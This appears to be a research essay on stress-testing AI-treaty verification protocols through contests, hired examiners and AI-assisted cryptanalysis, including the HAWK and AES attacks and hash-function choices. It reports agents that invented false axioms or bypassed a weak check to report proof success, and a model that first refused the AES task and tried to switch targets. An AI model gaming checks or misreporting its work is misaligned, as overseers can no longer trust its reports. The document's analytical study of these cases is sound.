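Expensive hardware limits the number of attackers. IFP acknowledges that only a handful of teams could be selected if they were given continuous access to clusters. The contest with the most realistic equipment would therefore have the fewest people looking for flaws, and it would exclude the unknown outsiders who make an open competition worthwhile.

Contests on cheap hardware avoid this. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) studied a contest on microcontrollers, the small chips inside household devices, and interviewed people who took part in its attack phase between 2021 and 2024. The boards are cheap enough that an organiser can give one to every team and let them ruin it. The early rounds of a verification contest could likewise put tamper-resistant enclosures and signing devices around cheap boards, and keep the AI chips for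 the finalists.

Cheap boards would not reveal flaws in the AI chips themselves. Longview was especially interested in flaws that nobody can patch after the chip is made. Finding those takes real chips, specialist laboratories and permission to destroy some of the equipment. A paid team suits that work better than an open call.

### Judges for rival states

In NIST's competitions the public does much of the analysis, but NIST sets the criteria and makes the final decision. Most cryptographers outside the United States have been willing to enter on those terms. A rival government choosing a protocol to police its own data centres would be less willing, particularly if its officials know the history of DES. According to the internal NSA history that Bernstein quotes, the agency helped the standards bureau before the DES competition opened and worked with IBM on the winning design, although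 IBM's product leader said publicly that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire".

IFP would put CAISI in charge of the prizes. It acknowledges that American involvement might make foreign governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed probably matters more than international support at this stage. That may be right for building prototypes, but trust seems to matter more than speed for a competition, because its main product is other people's confidence in the result. The organiser's trustworthiness was also among the main concerns of the participants in *Competing for Attention*.

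CAESAR relied on a committee of 17 voting experts based in ten countries, none of them China or Russia. Submitters who lobbied committee members privately risked disqualification. Bernstein promised, both to the members and in the public rules, that the committee would simply select ciphers and cite published analyses. It didn't publish analyses of its own, because Bernstein thought that requiring this would discourage good people from joining. Rival states would probably insist on written reasons, and would then have to accept that some experts will refuse to serve.

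An organiser can make agreement easier by giving the judges less to decide. Both governments can run the verifier themselves to check whether a forged proof passes. Human judges would settle only the remaining disputes, such as whether a physical attack was realistic. Each state could appoint two judges, and a fifth could come from a country that both accept. National AI institutes might supply some of the judges, though China is not among the ten members of the institutes' international network.

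It is worse for the judges to keep a broken design than to reject a sound one, because a treaty may come to depend on the broken design, while rejecting a sound one loses the states only one option. It would therefore be sensible to drop an entry when any two judges consider an attack serious, and to publish their reasons so that neither state can quietly remove designs it finds too effective.

### Attacks that agencies keep

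No prize is likely to persuade an intelligence agency to disclose a useful flaw. IFP says that a mock competition almost certainly could not match the attacks that leading states would mount against a real agreement, and it presents its challenge as an addition to testing by intelligence services. If no team breaks a protocol, the result shows only that well-funded civilian teams could not break it.

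A competition can even help an agency that keeps its attacks secret. The agency has to divide its effort while 20 designs are in use, but it can concentrate on a single winner. The NSA's historian recorded that the agency considered this in the 1970s, when one influential standard might have driven out competing ciphers and left it with fewer to worry about. An agency that can already break one of the finalists also has a reason to want that one to win, and it can make an honest case for that finalist based on speed.

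Banning agencies from taking part would not work, because they can hire consultants who deny the connection. CAESAR required every team to explain its design choices, analyse how somebody could have hidden a weakness in the cipher, and declare that it had hidden none. A dishonest team can sign the declaration, but it also has to invent a convincing reason for each suspicious choice, and other people may notice an unconvincing reason.

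The two states could also adopt two winners built on different principles and require a prover to satisfy both. If an agency has a one in five chance of secretly being able to break any given finalist, and those chances are independent, it has a one in 25 chance of being able to break both winners. The drawback is having to run two systems, and the benefit shrinks if both rely on the same hash function or secure chip.

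### Too many entries

The field is so small that a successful call for submissions could leave few people free to attack them. If ten teams of four entered, they would take up 40 of the 50 people whom IFP counts in technical AI verification. About 100 people came to *AViD Workshop 2026*, but many of them have other specialities and other jobs.

Most of the attackers would therefore have to be entrants. The organiser could require each team to publish a serious attempt to break two other entries before its own entry can advance, and assign those entries by lot so that teams don't choose the easiest. If each attempt takes 250 hours, ten teams would do 5,000 hours of attack work, and at least two rival teams would try to break each entry. Limiting the length of the specification would also help, since attackers would spend less of that time reading.

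### What $5 million buys

A sponsor with $5 million, which is within the range Longview offered for its whole programme, could spend it on a competition or on hired examiners. All figures in the comparison below are assumed.

The competition spends $1.5 million on hardware, enough for a few AI servers but not a full rack. Another $1 million pays for judges and administration, and $1 million helps the finalists build prototypes. The remaining $1.5 million goes to the best attacks in each round, so the organiser pays out all of it. If attackers value their time at $100 an hour and judge their chances correctly, the prizes attract 15,000 hours of work. The entrants' compulsory attacks add 5,000 hours.

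Half of these 20,000 hours are divided among the ten entries in the first round, and half among the four in the final. The winner therefore receives 1,000 + 2,500 = 3,500 hours. Competing teams hide their progress from each other, so half of that work repeats what another team has done.

Hired examiners need the same hardware and perhaps $500,000 for administration, which leaves $3 million. At $250 an hour, which matches the daily rate assumed earlier for the MinRoot meeting, this buys 12,000 hours. The examiners spend all that time on one design, and because they share notes, only a quarter of their work is duplicated.

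A sponsor could also combine the two by spending $750,000 on attack prizes, $500,000 on prototypes, $750,000 on administration, $1.5 million on hardware, and the remaining $1.5 million on having examiners study the winner. The final column shows this option. The chance of a flaw comes from the worked example in the section on hidden flaws.

| | Competition | Hired examiners | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
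| Hours spent on the chosen design | 3,500 | 12,000 | 8,200 |
| Hours without repetition | 1,750 | 9,000 | 5,600 |
| Chance of a flaw if nobody finds one | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Other finalists to fall back on | Up to three | None | Up to three |

Examiners give much more scrutiny per dollar to the design that a state would use than a competition does. Even if the prize money drew twice as many hours as guessed, the winning design would get only about a third as much useful work as the examiners would provide.

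But the examiners' 1 percent applies only if they find nothing. In this example, a design starts with a 50 percent chance of a flaw, so about half the time the examiners would break their only design, and the sponsor would have to wait for a repair or start again. With four finalists, the chance that at least one survives the competition is above 99 percent, if their flaws are independent. Spending the money on both a competition and examiners looks best on these assumptions. The examiners would break the competition's winner about one time in six, and they could then usually turn to another finalist.

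Even 12,000 hours, or seven and a half person-years, is less than half of what IBM spent on DES. A sponsor may still struggle to find people to do that much work, since nearly everyone qualified is already building something. A competition can draw on students and on cryptographers from other areas, who would work more slowly at first. Some of them would keep attacking verification protocols after the prize money ran out.

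## Cryptanalysis by AI models

A sponsor who can't find enough people for 12,000 hours of attack work may be able to use an AI model for some of it. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks that one of its models had found with little expert help, and security firms have used AI tools to find serious flaws in zkVMs. If models can also find attacks on AI verification protocols, the shortage of cryptanalysts matters much less than it did a year ago.

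### HAWK and seven-round AES

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed it among nine designs that had reached the third round of a competition for new signature standards. Even this competition was short of attackers. Liu (2025) posted *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* to its mailing list late in the second round, still encouraging people to attack the candidates.

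HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when an Anthropic researcher had the model Claude Mythos Preview analyze it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found, developed and verified a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work for HAWK-256, a small challenge instance, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack took three hours and 42 minutes to run on a 96-core server.

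The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

The attack recombines known tools. HAWK starts with a simple grid of points and hides it with a secret matrix B. The public key gives the lengths and angles of the disguised grid, and an attacker has to work out B from those. Other researchers had shown that anyone who finds a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid can recover the key, but nobody knew how to find one. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis use the public key alone to construct a second grid with half as many dimensions, in which one of the shortest vectors gives the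 symmetry. For HAWK-512, the designers had expected attackers to search for short vectors in blocks of 452 dimensions. The new attack needs blocks of 257, which reduces the estimated work from 2^150 to 2^108. That is still far too much computation to run, but it is less than the designers had claimed an attack would need.

HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June, and Anthropic published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter, a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement.

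It is less clear how much time the model saved. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack himself, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, though by then people presumably knew that an attack existed. Researchers might therefore have found the attack soon without the model. Most AI verification protocols have no specialists this close to finding their flaws, so a model could save much more time there.

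The AES result is a smaller advance on a much harder target. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the model improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version. This type of attack stores a huge table of partial calculations and looks for matches. Earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values for each lookup at one stage. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try each one. With some other savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, even after counting the extra work of computing the fingerprint. Nobody can run it because it needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.

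Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The model's improvement on Poseidon, the hash function in the Ethereum bounties, was less than tenfold.

### What the benchmark measured

*CryptanalysisBench*, by researchers at Anthropic and several universities, measures how often models find flaws in a set of 191 cryptographic designs, which can't be inferred from four successes chosen for publication. Tier 1 contains 49 designs that people had already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 with no published attack that the researchers considered practical enough, and the models tried these at full strength and in three weakened versions. For each design, a model gets the source code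 and two hours to write an attack program. The researchers then run the program against fresh secret keys, so nobody has to judge whether the attack sounds convincing.

| Model | Tier 1 designs broken (of 49) | Tier 2 designs broken in any version (of 142) | Success rate on Tier 2 at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
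| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |

Together, the models broke 14 Tier 2 designs at full strength, but ten of these attacks exploited programming mistakes in the published code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design itself.

SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. It normally scrambles its internal state, which contains the key, before it processes any data. The 128-bit version skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests one encryption of an empty message and one of a single block can read the state after only one scramble, undo the scramble and recover the key. Two of the models found this attack independently.

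KINDI is an encryption scheme whose designers left out a standard safety check to save time. More than one ciphertext can decrypt to the same key, but the designers thought they had proved a lemma ruling this out, which would have made the check unnecessary. Mythos 5 altered ciphertexts slightly, observed which ones still decrypted to the same key, and used the results to work out the secret.

These two cases only partly support the idea that models do best on neglected designs, which would be convenient for AI verification. SpoC had received some attention, since *CryptanalysisBench* cites three papers from 2020. Their attacks worked only on versions with fewer steps or on the 64-bit variant, and apparently nobody had considered what happens when the message is empty. The benchmark paper cites no earlier attack on KINDI. HAWK was broken even though specialists had worked on it for years.

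The time and money each attack took may be a better guide. The attack on SpoC was found within a two-hour run, the one on HAWK took 60 hours and $100,000, and the one on AES took a week and the same amount of money for a modest speedup. We would expect this pattern if earlier attackers had removed the easy flaws, and AI verification protocols have had far less attention than HAWK. However, four designs chosen for their results are weak evidence, and AES is also much messier mathematically than a signature scheme, which makes it harder to analyze regardless of how many people have studied it.

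A benchmark also estimates how often a model finds a flaw that exists, and no such estimate is available for human reviewers. Mythos 5 broke six in seven of the Tier 1 designs. If it did as well on a new protocol with a 50 percent chance of a flaw, a search that found nothing would lower that chance to 12.5 percent. This estimate is too optimistic, because a model may remember published attacks from its training, and Tier 1 contains only flaws that people had already found and could exploit with little computation. When the researchers tested six models on AIMer, a signature scheme with a new attack published in May 2026, none of them reproduced the attack's main method, although some found a simpler one that needs more data. If the true success rate on a new protocol is 30 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to only 41 percent. Newer models would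 probably do better, so someone would have to keep measuring the success rate.

### Flaws in zero-knowledge proof systems

AI tools have already found flaws in the kind of software that proofs of inference use. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how the company Axiom ran its tool on the system that secures Starknet, a blockchain holding about $400 million of users' assets. The prompt was general and didn't single out any component.

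The verifier in that system adds up several totals and accepts the proof only if they sum to zero. The prover supplied one of the totals, but the Fiat–Shamir hash did not include it. OtterSec had reported the same mistake in six other systems three months earlier. The AI tool used this omission to forge a proof of a wrong multiplication, which the unmodified verifiers accepted.

The audited code from July 2025 was sound, and programmers introduced the flaw when they reorganised it in June 2026. Sun originally wrote that the flaw had survived a human audit, but later corrected this. Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June, so it had existed for at most five days, compared with an average of about seven years for flaws in OpenSSL. One case doesn't establish a new average, but it shows why a state should want continuous searches as well as an audit before signing.

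Starknet's users were safe because only an authorised prover could have exploited the mistake. Under a treaty, the same restriction would not protect the other parties, because the authorised prover is the party that might cheat.

*AI meets Cryptography 2*, by the security firm zkSecurity, reports that the firm's AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, Axiom's own zkVM. The flaw let a malicious prover fake a type of equation on elliptic curves, but it affected only programs that used the library. Each firm's tool found something serious in a system that other people had worked hard to secure, so it is probably worth running more than one tool.

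Models can also help human auditors prepare by building analysis tools. Miden is a new zkVM with its own programming language, and there were almost no tools for examining programs written in it. Dahlgren (2026) says in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build those tools, including a program that turns compiled code back into readable code and a mathematical model of how Miden runs programs. The tools exposed an unchecked input that would have let a prover forge signatures and steal funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct. An unusual treaty protocol would probably need the same kind of preparation, and few sponsors could have afforded it using only human programmers.

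As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a flaw found by AI in a dedicated AI verification protocol. This is probably because few people have used models to look for one, more than because the protocols are secure.

### Checking what the models find

The model took about a week to develop the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right, partly because they were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject first. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck in cryptography as models produce results faster than anyone can study them.

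An AI model can produce an attack that looks correct but isn't, and an expert may need days to find the mistake. Reviewers of an AI verification protocol should therefore first identify which flaws they could demonstrate by running a test.

| Flaw | What demonstrates it | Can running code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A value missing from the Fiat–Shamir hash | An accepted proof of a false claim | Yes |
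| A hollow model | A program that gives the declared model's answers with much less computing | Yes |
| A tolerance too loose for recomputation | A forged training record that the verifier accepts | Yes, given enough GPUs |
| A hidden channel in a device's signatures | Recovery of a secret that the tester planted | Yes |
| A soundness error of 2^-30 where the designers claimed 2^-40 | A mathematical argument | Only in a weakened version |
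| A gap in a security proof, with no known attack | A mathematical argument | No |
| A chip that leaks its signing key when someone opens it | A physical attack on the chip | No |

The first four include most of the flaws that outsiders have found in this field. Designers can also make more attacks checkable by publishing challenge instances, and HAWK-256 served this purpose well. The estimates for full-size HAWK still rest on calculation, but they are much easier to believe when the same method recovers real keys from the small version.

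AI models can do some of the checking. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack that would break HAWK much more thoroughly if four plausible assumptions held. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a cryptographer's test of the attack with two commercial models, which took 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts. At the smallest size, the attack's crucial step worked 17 times in 2,467 tries. At twice that size, it failed in all 51 tries, and a quantity that governs the chance of success had grown about 360-fold. Saarinen concluded that one of the assumptions was false. He stresses that the models needed steady direction, and found it useful to have models from different companies check each other.

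Machine-checked proofs could help where no experiment can settle the question. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. But an agent can also cheat at proofs. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the conditions it had to prove for a cryptographic library. People who audited the work by hand found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false.

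*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes another agent that bypassed a weak check and reported success. It also describes code that was wrong even though every proof was valid, because nobody had asked for a proof of the right property. One example was an encoder that worked for only one choice of parameters.

No program can yet simply test whether a security argument written for human readers is correct. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that relies on written rules for searching a proof, a list of known flaws for each case, and a guide to how much credit a finding deserves. Experts revise these whenever they find a case that the rules missed. This should let experts apply their judgement to more proofs, but the system still needs experts to supply it.

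### What it would cost to search every protocol

Nobody has published a count of AI verification schemes. The six schemes for checking inference in the earlier table, DiFR and the method for detecting stolen weights make eight. zkLLM, DeepProve, FlashProve, FlashProve-Next, Sable, zkLLMPoT, Cankaya and colleagues' cable taps, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' training protocol bring the total to 16. There are certainly others, so this estimate assumes 20. Searching every scheme once, at $100,000 each, would cost $2 million, about half of the $4.1 million in grants that Baker and colleagues found for 2024.

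Checking could cost nearly as much as searching. Two people working for a month put in about 320 hours, which costs $80,000 at the $250 an hour assumed earlier for hired examiners. If each of the 20 searches produced one claim as hard to check as the AES attack, checking them all would take 6,400 expert-hours. That is four fifths of the 8,000 hours a year that the 50 specialists in the earlier example have for attacks. False claims would take up still more time. A sponsor with $2 million should probably spend half of it searching the ten most important schemes and keep the other half for checking.

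Starting with schemes whose flaws can be shown by running code would also be wise. A proof of inference for a small model is ideal, because the attacking model can generate forgeries and test them against the verifier without human help. If nobody has built a combined treaty scheme, the attacking model has nothing to test its attacks on, and a $100,000 search of the scheme's documents would mostly produce arguments for people to read.

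The Starknet case suggests repeating the search whenever the code changes. Fully searching all 20 schemes four times a year would cost $8 million a year, though searching only the changes should be cheaper.

These are modest sums for governments. A failed attack can hurt a human cryptanalyst's career, but if an AI search finds nothing, the sponsor only loses some money. The sponsor can also publish the prompts, the budget and a complete log of the failed ideas, a record that human cryptanalysis has rarely provided. Anyone with access to the same model can then repeat the search or continue from where it stopped.

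### People still choose the targets

The record of the AES work shows how much depended on the researcher's choice of target. The model first refused the task on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and later it proposed switching to an easier cipher. The researcher told it to stay with AES and find something worth publishing. These instructions contained almost no cryptography, but they directed a billion tokens of work at AES. They also reflected the same concern for prestige that steers human cryptanalysts away from obscure protocols.

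Even if AI models make attacks easier, researchers may still apply these models to the same famous problems. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of University of California cryptographers separately used GPT-5.6 on one problem, and both efforts produced a proof. Some duplication is useful as a check, but neither effort examined a design that nobody had studied before.

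A sponsor can correct this just by paying for the search and naming the protocol, which is far easier than changing what cryptographers find interesting. It should also say what counts as cheating. A model asked to make a data centre appear busier than it is might quickly find the idea of a hollow model, which it might never find if asked to forge a proof.

### Access for attackers and defenders

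Public reviewers can't always use the best models. *CryptanalysisBench* could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work, and it tested Mythos 5 only because some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The safeguards are meant to keep criminals from using the models to break into systems, but they also stop independent cryptographers from using them to examine a protocol that a treaty might rely on.

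The benchmark suggests that access to a stronger model matters more than money for longer runs. Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 Tier 2 designs in two hours and of 75 in sixteen hours. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, broke only 24 in two hours. A state with a better model than the public could therefore find flaws that the public would miss even with a much larger budget. If both have the same model, a state that spends eight times as much still gains an advantage, but a smaller one. Some of these breaks exploited mistakes in how the researchers weakened the designs, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

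Weaker models are still useful to experts. Saarinen's AI experiments also led to a new attack on certain versions of McEliece, an old encryption scheme. The attack solved five instances left over from a public challenge that closed in 2024, three of them in a few minutes each on a laptop. The solutions would have earned $50,000 while the contest was open. Saarinen compares the restrictions on American models to the US government's efforts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography.

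No company appears to have set up a programme that gives reviewers of AI verification protocols access to its strongest models, though Anthropic has worked with academics on its benchmark and announced a workshop on AI and cryptography. A programme for treaty protocols could approve named reviewers from several countries, lift the relevant safeguards for them and limit their work to agreed designs. Both governments would want their own reviewers included and would need a way to confirm that the company was not giving one side a weaker model.

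Anthropic shared advance copies of its July results with American government and industry partners. That is reasonable for a cipher that protects American banks, but if the target had been a verification protocol between the United States and China, the United States would have learned of the flaw before China. To prevent this, the companies with the strongest models would have to agree in advance to notify both countries at the same time.

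AI companies may already have cryptanalytic results that nobody outside has seen. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that cryptography was missing from the 376 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, and relays a report that AI companies have begun discreetly testing whether their internal models can break important protocols. The report is second-hand, and the absence of cryptography could have other explanations, but a company that found such a break would have good reasons not to announce it immediately.

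A state can run the same search in secret, and models that speed up both sides equally don't improve the public's chance of finding a flaw first. At $100,000 a search, even a small country could afford to look for flaws in a protocol, and it could start without a team of cryptanalysts. Public searches therefore have to start at least as early as the states' searches, ideally before negotiators settle on a design, so that designers can repair any flaw without reopening a treaty.

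## Building from components that are already well studied

Designers can also reduce how much of a protocol needs new cryptanalysis. A protocol can commit to its records with SHA-256 and sign them with a standard signature scheme, both of which researchers have publicly tried to break for decades. The few available cryptanalysts can then spend their time on the rest of the protocol.

Suppose a protocol has five new parts, each with a 20 percent chance of a flaw, and reviewers divide 2,000 expert-hours equally among them. If they find nothing, the detection rates from the worked example in the section on hidden flaws imply a 45 percent chance that at least one part is flawed. If the designers instead replaced three of the parts with standard ones that each have a 1 percent chance of a flaw, and reviewers spent all 2,000 hours on the other two and found nothing, that chance would be 14 percent.

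### Why Ethereum wanted a special hash

Ethereum's experience with Poseidon shows why designers choose new components and why they may regret it. In a 2018 talk, *New hash functions for Ethereum, SNARKs, and STARKs*, Khovratovich called for hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Proofs in the cryptocurrency Zcash originally took more than 40 seconds to create, partly because SHA-256 was slow to prove.

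SHA-256, unlike Poseidon, relies on bitwise operations. To express it in arithmetic modulo a large prime, a programmer has to split each 32-bit word into bits and prove that every bit is 0 or 1. Even a simple operation like XOR on two bits a and b becomes a + b − 2ab. That formula contains a multiplication, the step that takes the most computation in many proof systems, and XORing two words takes 32 of them.

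The speed of proving hashes mattered because of Ethereum's plans to protect itself against quantum computers. Its validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, use signatures that a large quantum computer could forge. The proposed replacement relies only on a hash function, but each signature takes about 3,000 bytes instead of 96, so the network would need proofs that each replace thousands of signatures. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* calculates that the network would have to prove roughly 374,000 hashes a second, since about 28,000 validators vote in each 12-second slot and checking one signature takes about 160 hashes. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had estimated that 200,000 a second would be enough.

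### Proof systems that suit ordinary hashes

On 13 August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon and moving to SHA or BLAKE, two families of conventional hash functions, for Ethereum's core. Nobody had published a practical break of any recommended full-round version of Poseidon. Drake's main reason was that proof systems had become fast enough without it. He wrote that, in hindsight, the key was to design proof systems around hashes rather than the reverse.

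The faster systems use binary fields, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding two bits is then the same as XOR, so XOR no longer needs a multiplication. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) uses this approach to prove large batches of ordinary hashes. The speeds below are for one core of an Apple M4 Max chip, and each operation processes one block of data.

| Hash function | Operations proved per second | Proving time compared with computing the hash |
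|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | Under 250 times |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | About 170 times |
| Keccak | 30,700 | About 245 times |

Flock proves more than 660,000 BLAKE3 operations a second on ten cores, above the 374,000 that Ethereum might need. If SHA-256 proving sped up by the same factor, it would reach about 340,000 a second, slightly below that requirement but fast enough by Buterin's calculation.

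Rothblum, who works at the proof company Succinct, says that Flock is a research prototype and advises against using it in production. Flock proves many copies of one fixed calculation, while a zkVM can prove any program but takes at least ten thousand times as long as running the program. The comparison with ordinary hashing leaves out Apple's special instructions for SHA, and including them would make Flock's overhead look larger. Drake's figure of about a million hashes a second relies partly on an automated optimisation project that has published no paper.

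The progress doesn't depend on one team, though. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports another binary-field system that proves the SHA-256 hash of a two-kilobyte message 4.2 times as fast as Flock. That hash takes only 33 operations, and Flock is designed for large batches, so the result doesn't show which is faster for Ethereum.

AI verification could benefit from the same advance. In the training protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the zkVM proofs would presumably have to show that the data in a step match the hash that a network tap recorded. If proving SHA-256 takes little enough compute, the taps and the proofs can both use it.

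### Keeping the choice open

Rothblum makes two arguments against hashes designed for proofs. The first is that these hashes have faced far fewer attacks than SHA-256 or Keccak, and their algebraic structure has repeatedly helped attackers. The second is that they tie users to one kind of arithmetic, because each hash is efficient only in proof systems that use the field it was designed for. As one of Flock's designers, Rothblum has an interest in the outcome, but he also sits on the Poseidon programme's advisory board and so knows the case for Poseidon well.

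The second argument is especially relevant to a treaty. If two states build a proof-friendly hash into thousands of sealed network taps, and a much faster proof system with different arithmetic appears two years later, they can't benefit from it without replacing the taps. A standard hash would work with either system.

Buterin had raised a similar concern in February 2026, when someone complained that Ethereum, unlike rival blockchains, did not have Poseidon built in as a precompile, a fast function that any program can call. He replied that the Foundation's research had already found problems in Poseidon2 that might require more rounds or a return to the original version. If Ethereum had built in Poseidon2, everyone would have had to move off it, but every new version of the Ethereum software would still have had to include it. Negotiators could avoid the equivalent problem by listing the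 approved hash functions in a technical annex that both sides can amend without reopening the treaty.

In November the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already used elsewhere. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, quotes them as wanting "the largest public body of cryptanalysis". They rejected BLAKE3, although it is faster to prove, because few people had published attacks on it and it has only seven rounds. BLAKE3 dates from 2020, so even some conventional hashes have had much less scrutiny than others. Keccak won NIST's competition for the SHA-3 standard, and Khovratovich points to a public catalogue of attacks on every candidate in that competition.

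### When a standard component weakens

Long use does not guarantee that a component will stay safe. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers using unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, the companies gave the details to the American government but not to the public. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

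The next day the Ethereum Foundation warned users to treat the elliptic curve BN254 as insecure. Many zero-knowledge applications rely on it. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the warning concerned attacks by today's computers, though the Foundation considered the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. Buterin added that a nation-state might be able to break BLS12-381, the curve used for validators' signatures. He was relying on unverified rumours, and outsiders cannot check the claim while the methods stay secret.

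A careful designer could easily have chosen BN254 a few years ago because so many people used it. Hash functions have an advantage because a designer can build both commitments and signatures from a hash alone, which leaves fewer assumptions to worry about.

As with Anthropic's July results, the American government learned the details before other countries did. If a treaty protocol let either side require a switch to another approved component, a state that knew a component was weak could protect itself without knowing the attack.

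### Taking one protocol apart

The lightweight proof of inference by Anchuri and colleagues combines standard cryptography with several new ideas. The prover commits to the model's weights and to the trace, which lists the values that every neuron produced. The verifier then picks random paths through the network. For each neuron on a path, the prover reveals the neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections, and the verifier recomputes the neuron's value.

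The commitments use Merkle trees. The prover hashes each value, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To reveal one value out of a million, the prover sends it with about 20 hashes, which let the verifier confirm that the value belongs to the tree.

| Part | Status | Who is best placed to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree commitments | Standard | Hash cryptanalysts, who have already done much of the work |
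| Method of adding commitments to an idealised test | Standard, though the paper only sketches the proof | Protocol theorists |
| Assumption that different models leave different traces | New | Machine-learning researchers who build deceptive inputs and models |
| Random-path sampling | New | Theorists who study tests that read only part of the data |
| Tolerance for rounding errors | New | Numerical analysts who know GPUs |
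| Permitted difference between the true and claimed outputs | New | Language-model researchers |

The standard parts add almost nothing to the chance that a false answer passes, so the protocol's security depends on the new ones. Anchuri and colleagues prove that a substituted model will usually fail if models with clearly different outputs have clearly different traces and the sampling detects the difference. They support both conditions with experiments. One used 3,522 pictures of dogs to compare a network that distinguishes dogs from cats with one that distinguishes dogs from squirrels.

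That comparison measures how two models differ when nobody is trying to make them look alike. But a cheater could train a cheaper model to imitate the declared model's internal values. The researchers' own forgeries all failed, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

They describe a limit of the sampling rule. A prover can falsify one neuron's value and compute all the later layers correctly from it, so that only the check on that neuron fails. In a layer with N neurons, a random path finds the change with probability 1/N. If N is 4,096, a reasonable width for a language model of the size they tested, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 percent chance of catching the change. Those paths would cover about 95 percent of the neurons in that layer, so sampling would save very little work.

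The protocol's formal description requires the recomputed value to equal the claimed one, so a working verifier would need to allow for GPU rounding. This tolerance raises the same difficulty that defeated proof-of-learning. The smallest deviation Anchuri and colleagues measured in one set of forgeries was 0.031, but a better forgery might deviate less.

The security definition also ignores outputs that differ from the correct ones by less than a chosen distance. A compressed copy of the declared model might stay within that distance while using much less computation. Full protection against a prover who can forge anything remains an open problem for language models. The protocol reveals weights to the verifier. Rival states would not accept this, so a treaty version would need another component to hide the weights.

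### Sound parts joined unsoundly

Designers can still combine standard components unsafely. All six proof systems in OtterSec's report used the standard Fiat–Shamir transformation but left something out of the hash.

Adding Fiat–Shamir to a test meant for live audits is a worse mistake, and a designer can make it without any error in the code. Fiat–Shamir lets a prover retry in private, so a cheating prover who passes a path test 1 percent of the time needs about 100 attempts on average to pass.

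Signatures can fail in a similar way. XMSS, a respected hash-based signature scheme, uses a new one-time key for every signature, and its security guarantee fails if the signer reuses one. A company that controls its own equipment can manage this risk. Under a treaty, the signing device may sit inside the other state's data centre, where the host could try to roll the device's memory back to an earlier point so that it reuses a key. NIST's SLH-DSA standard avoids this problem because the signer doesn't have to keep track of which keys it has used.

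A proof system may also rely on mathematics unrelated to its hash. Many hash-based proofs use Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundancy to data so that tampering affects many positions. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, found that a class of these proofs gives less protection than people had assumed, a problem that replacing Poseidon with Keccak would not fix.

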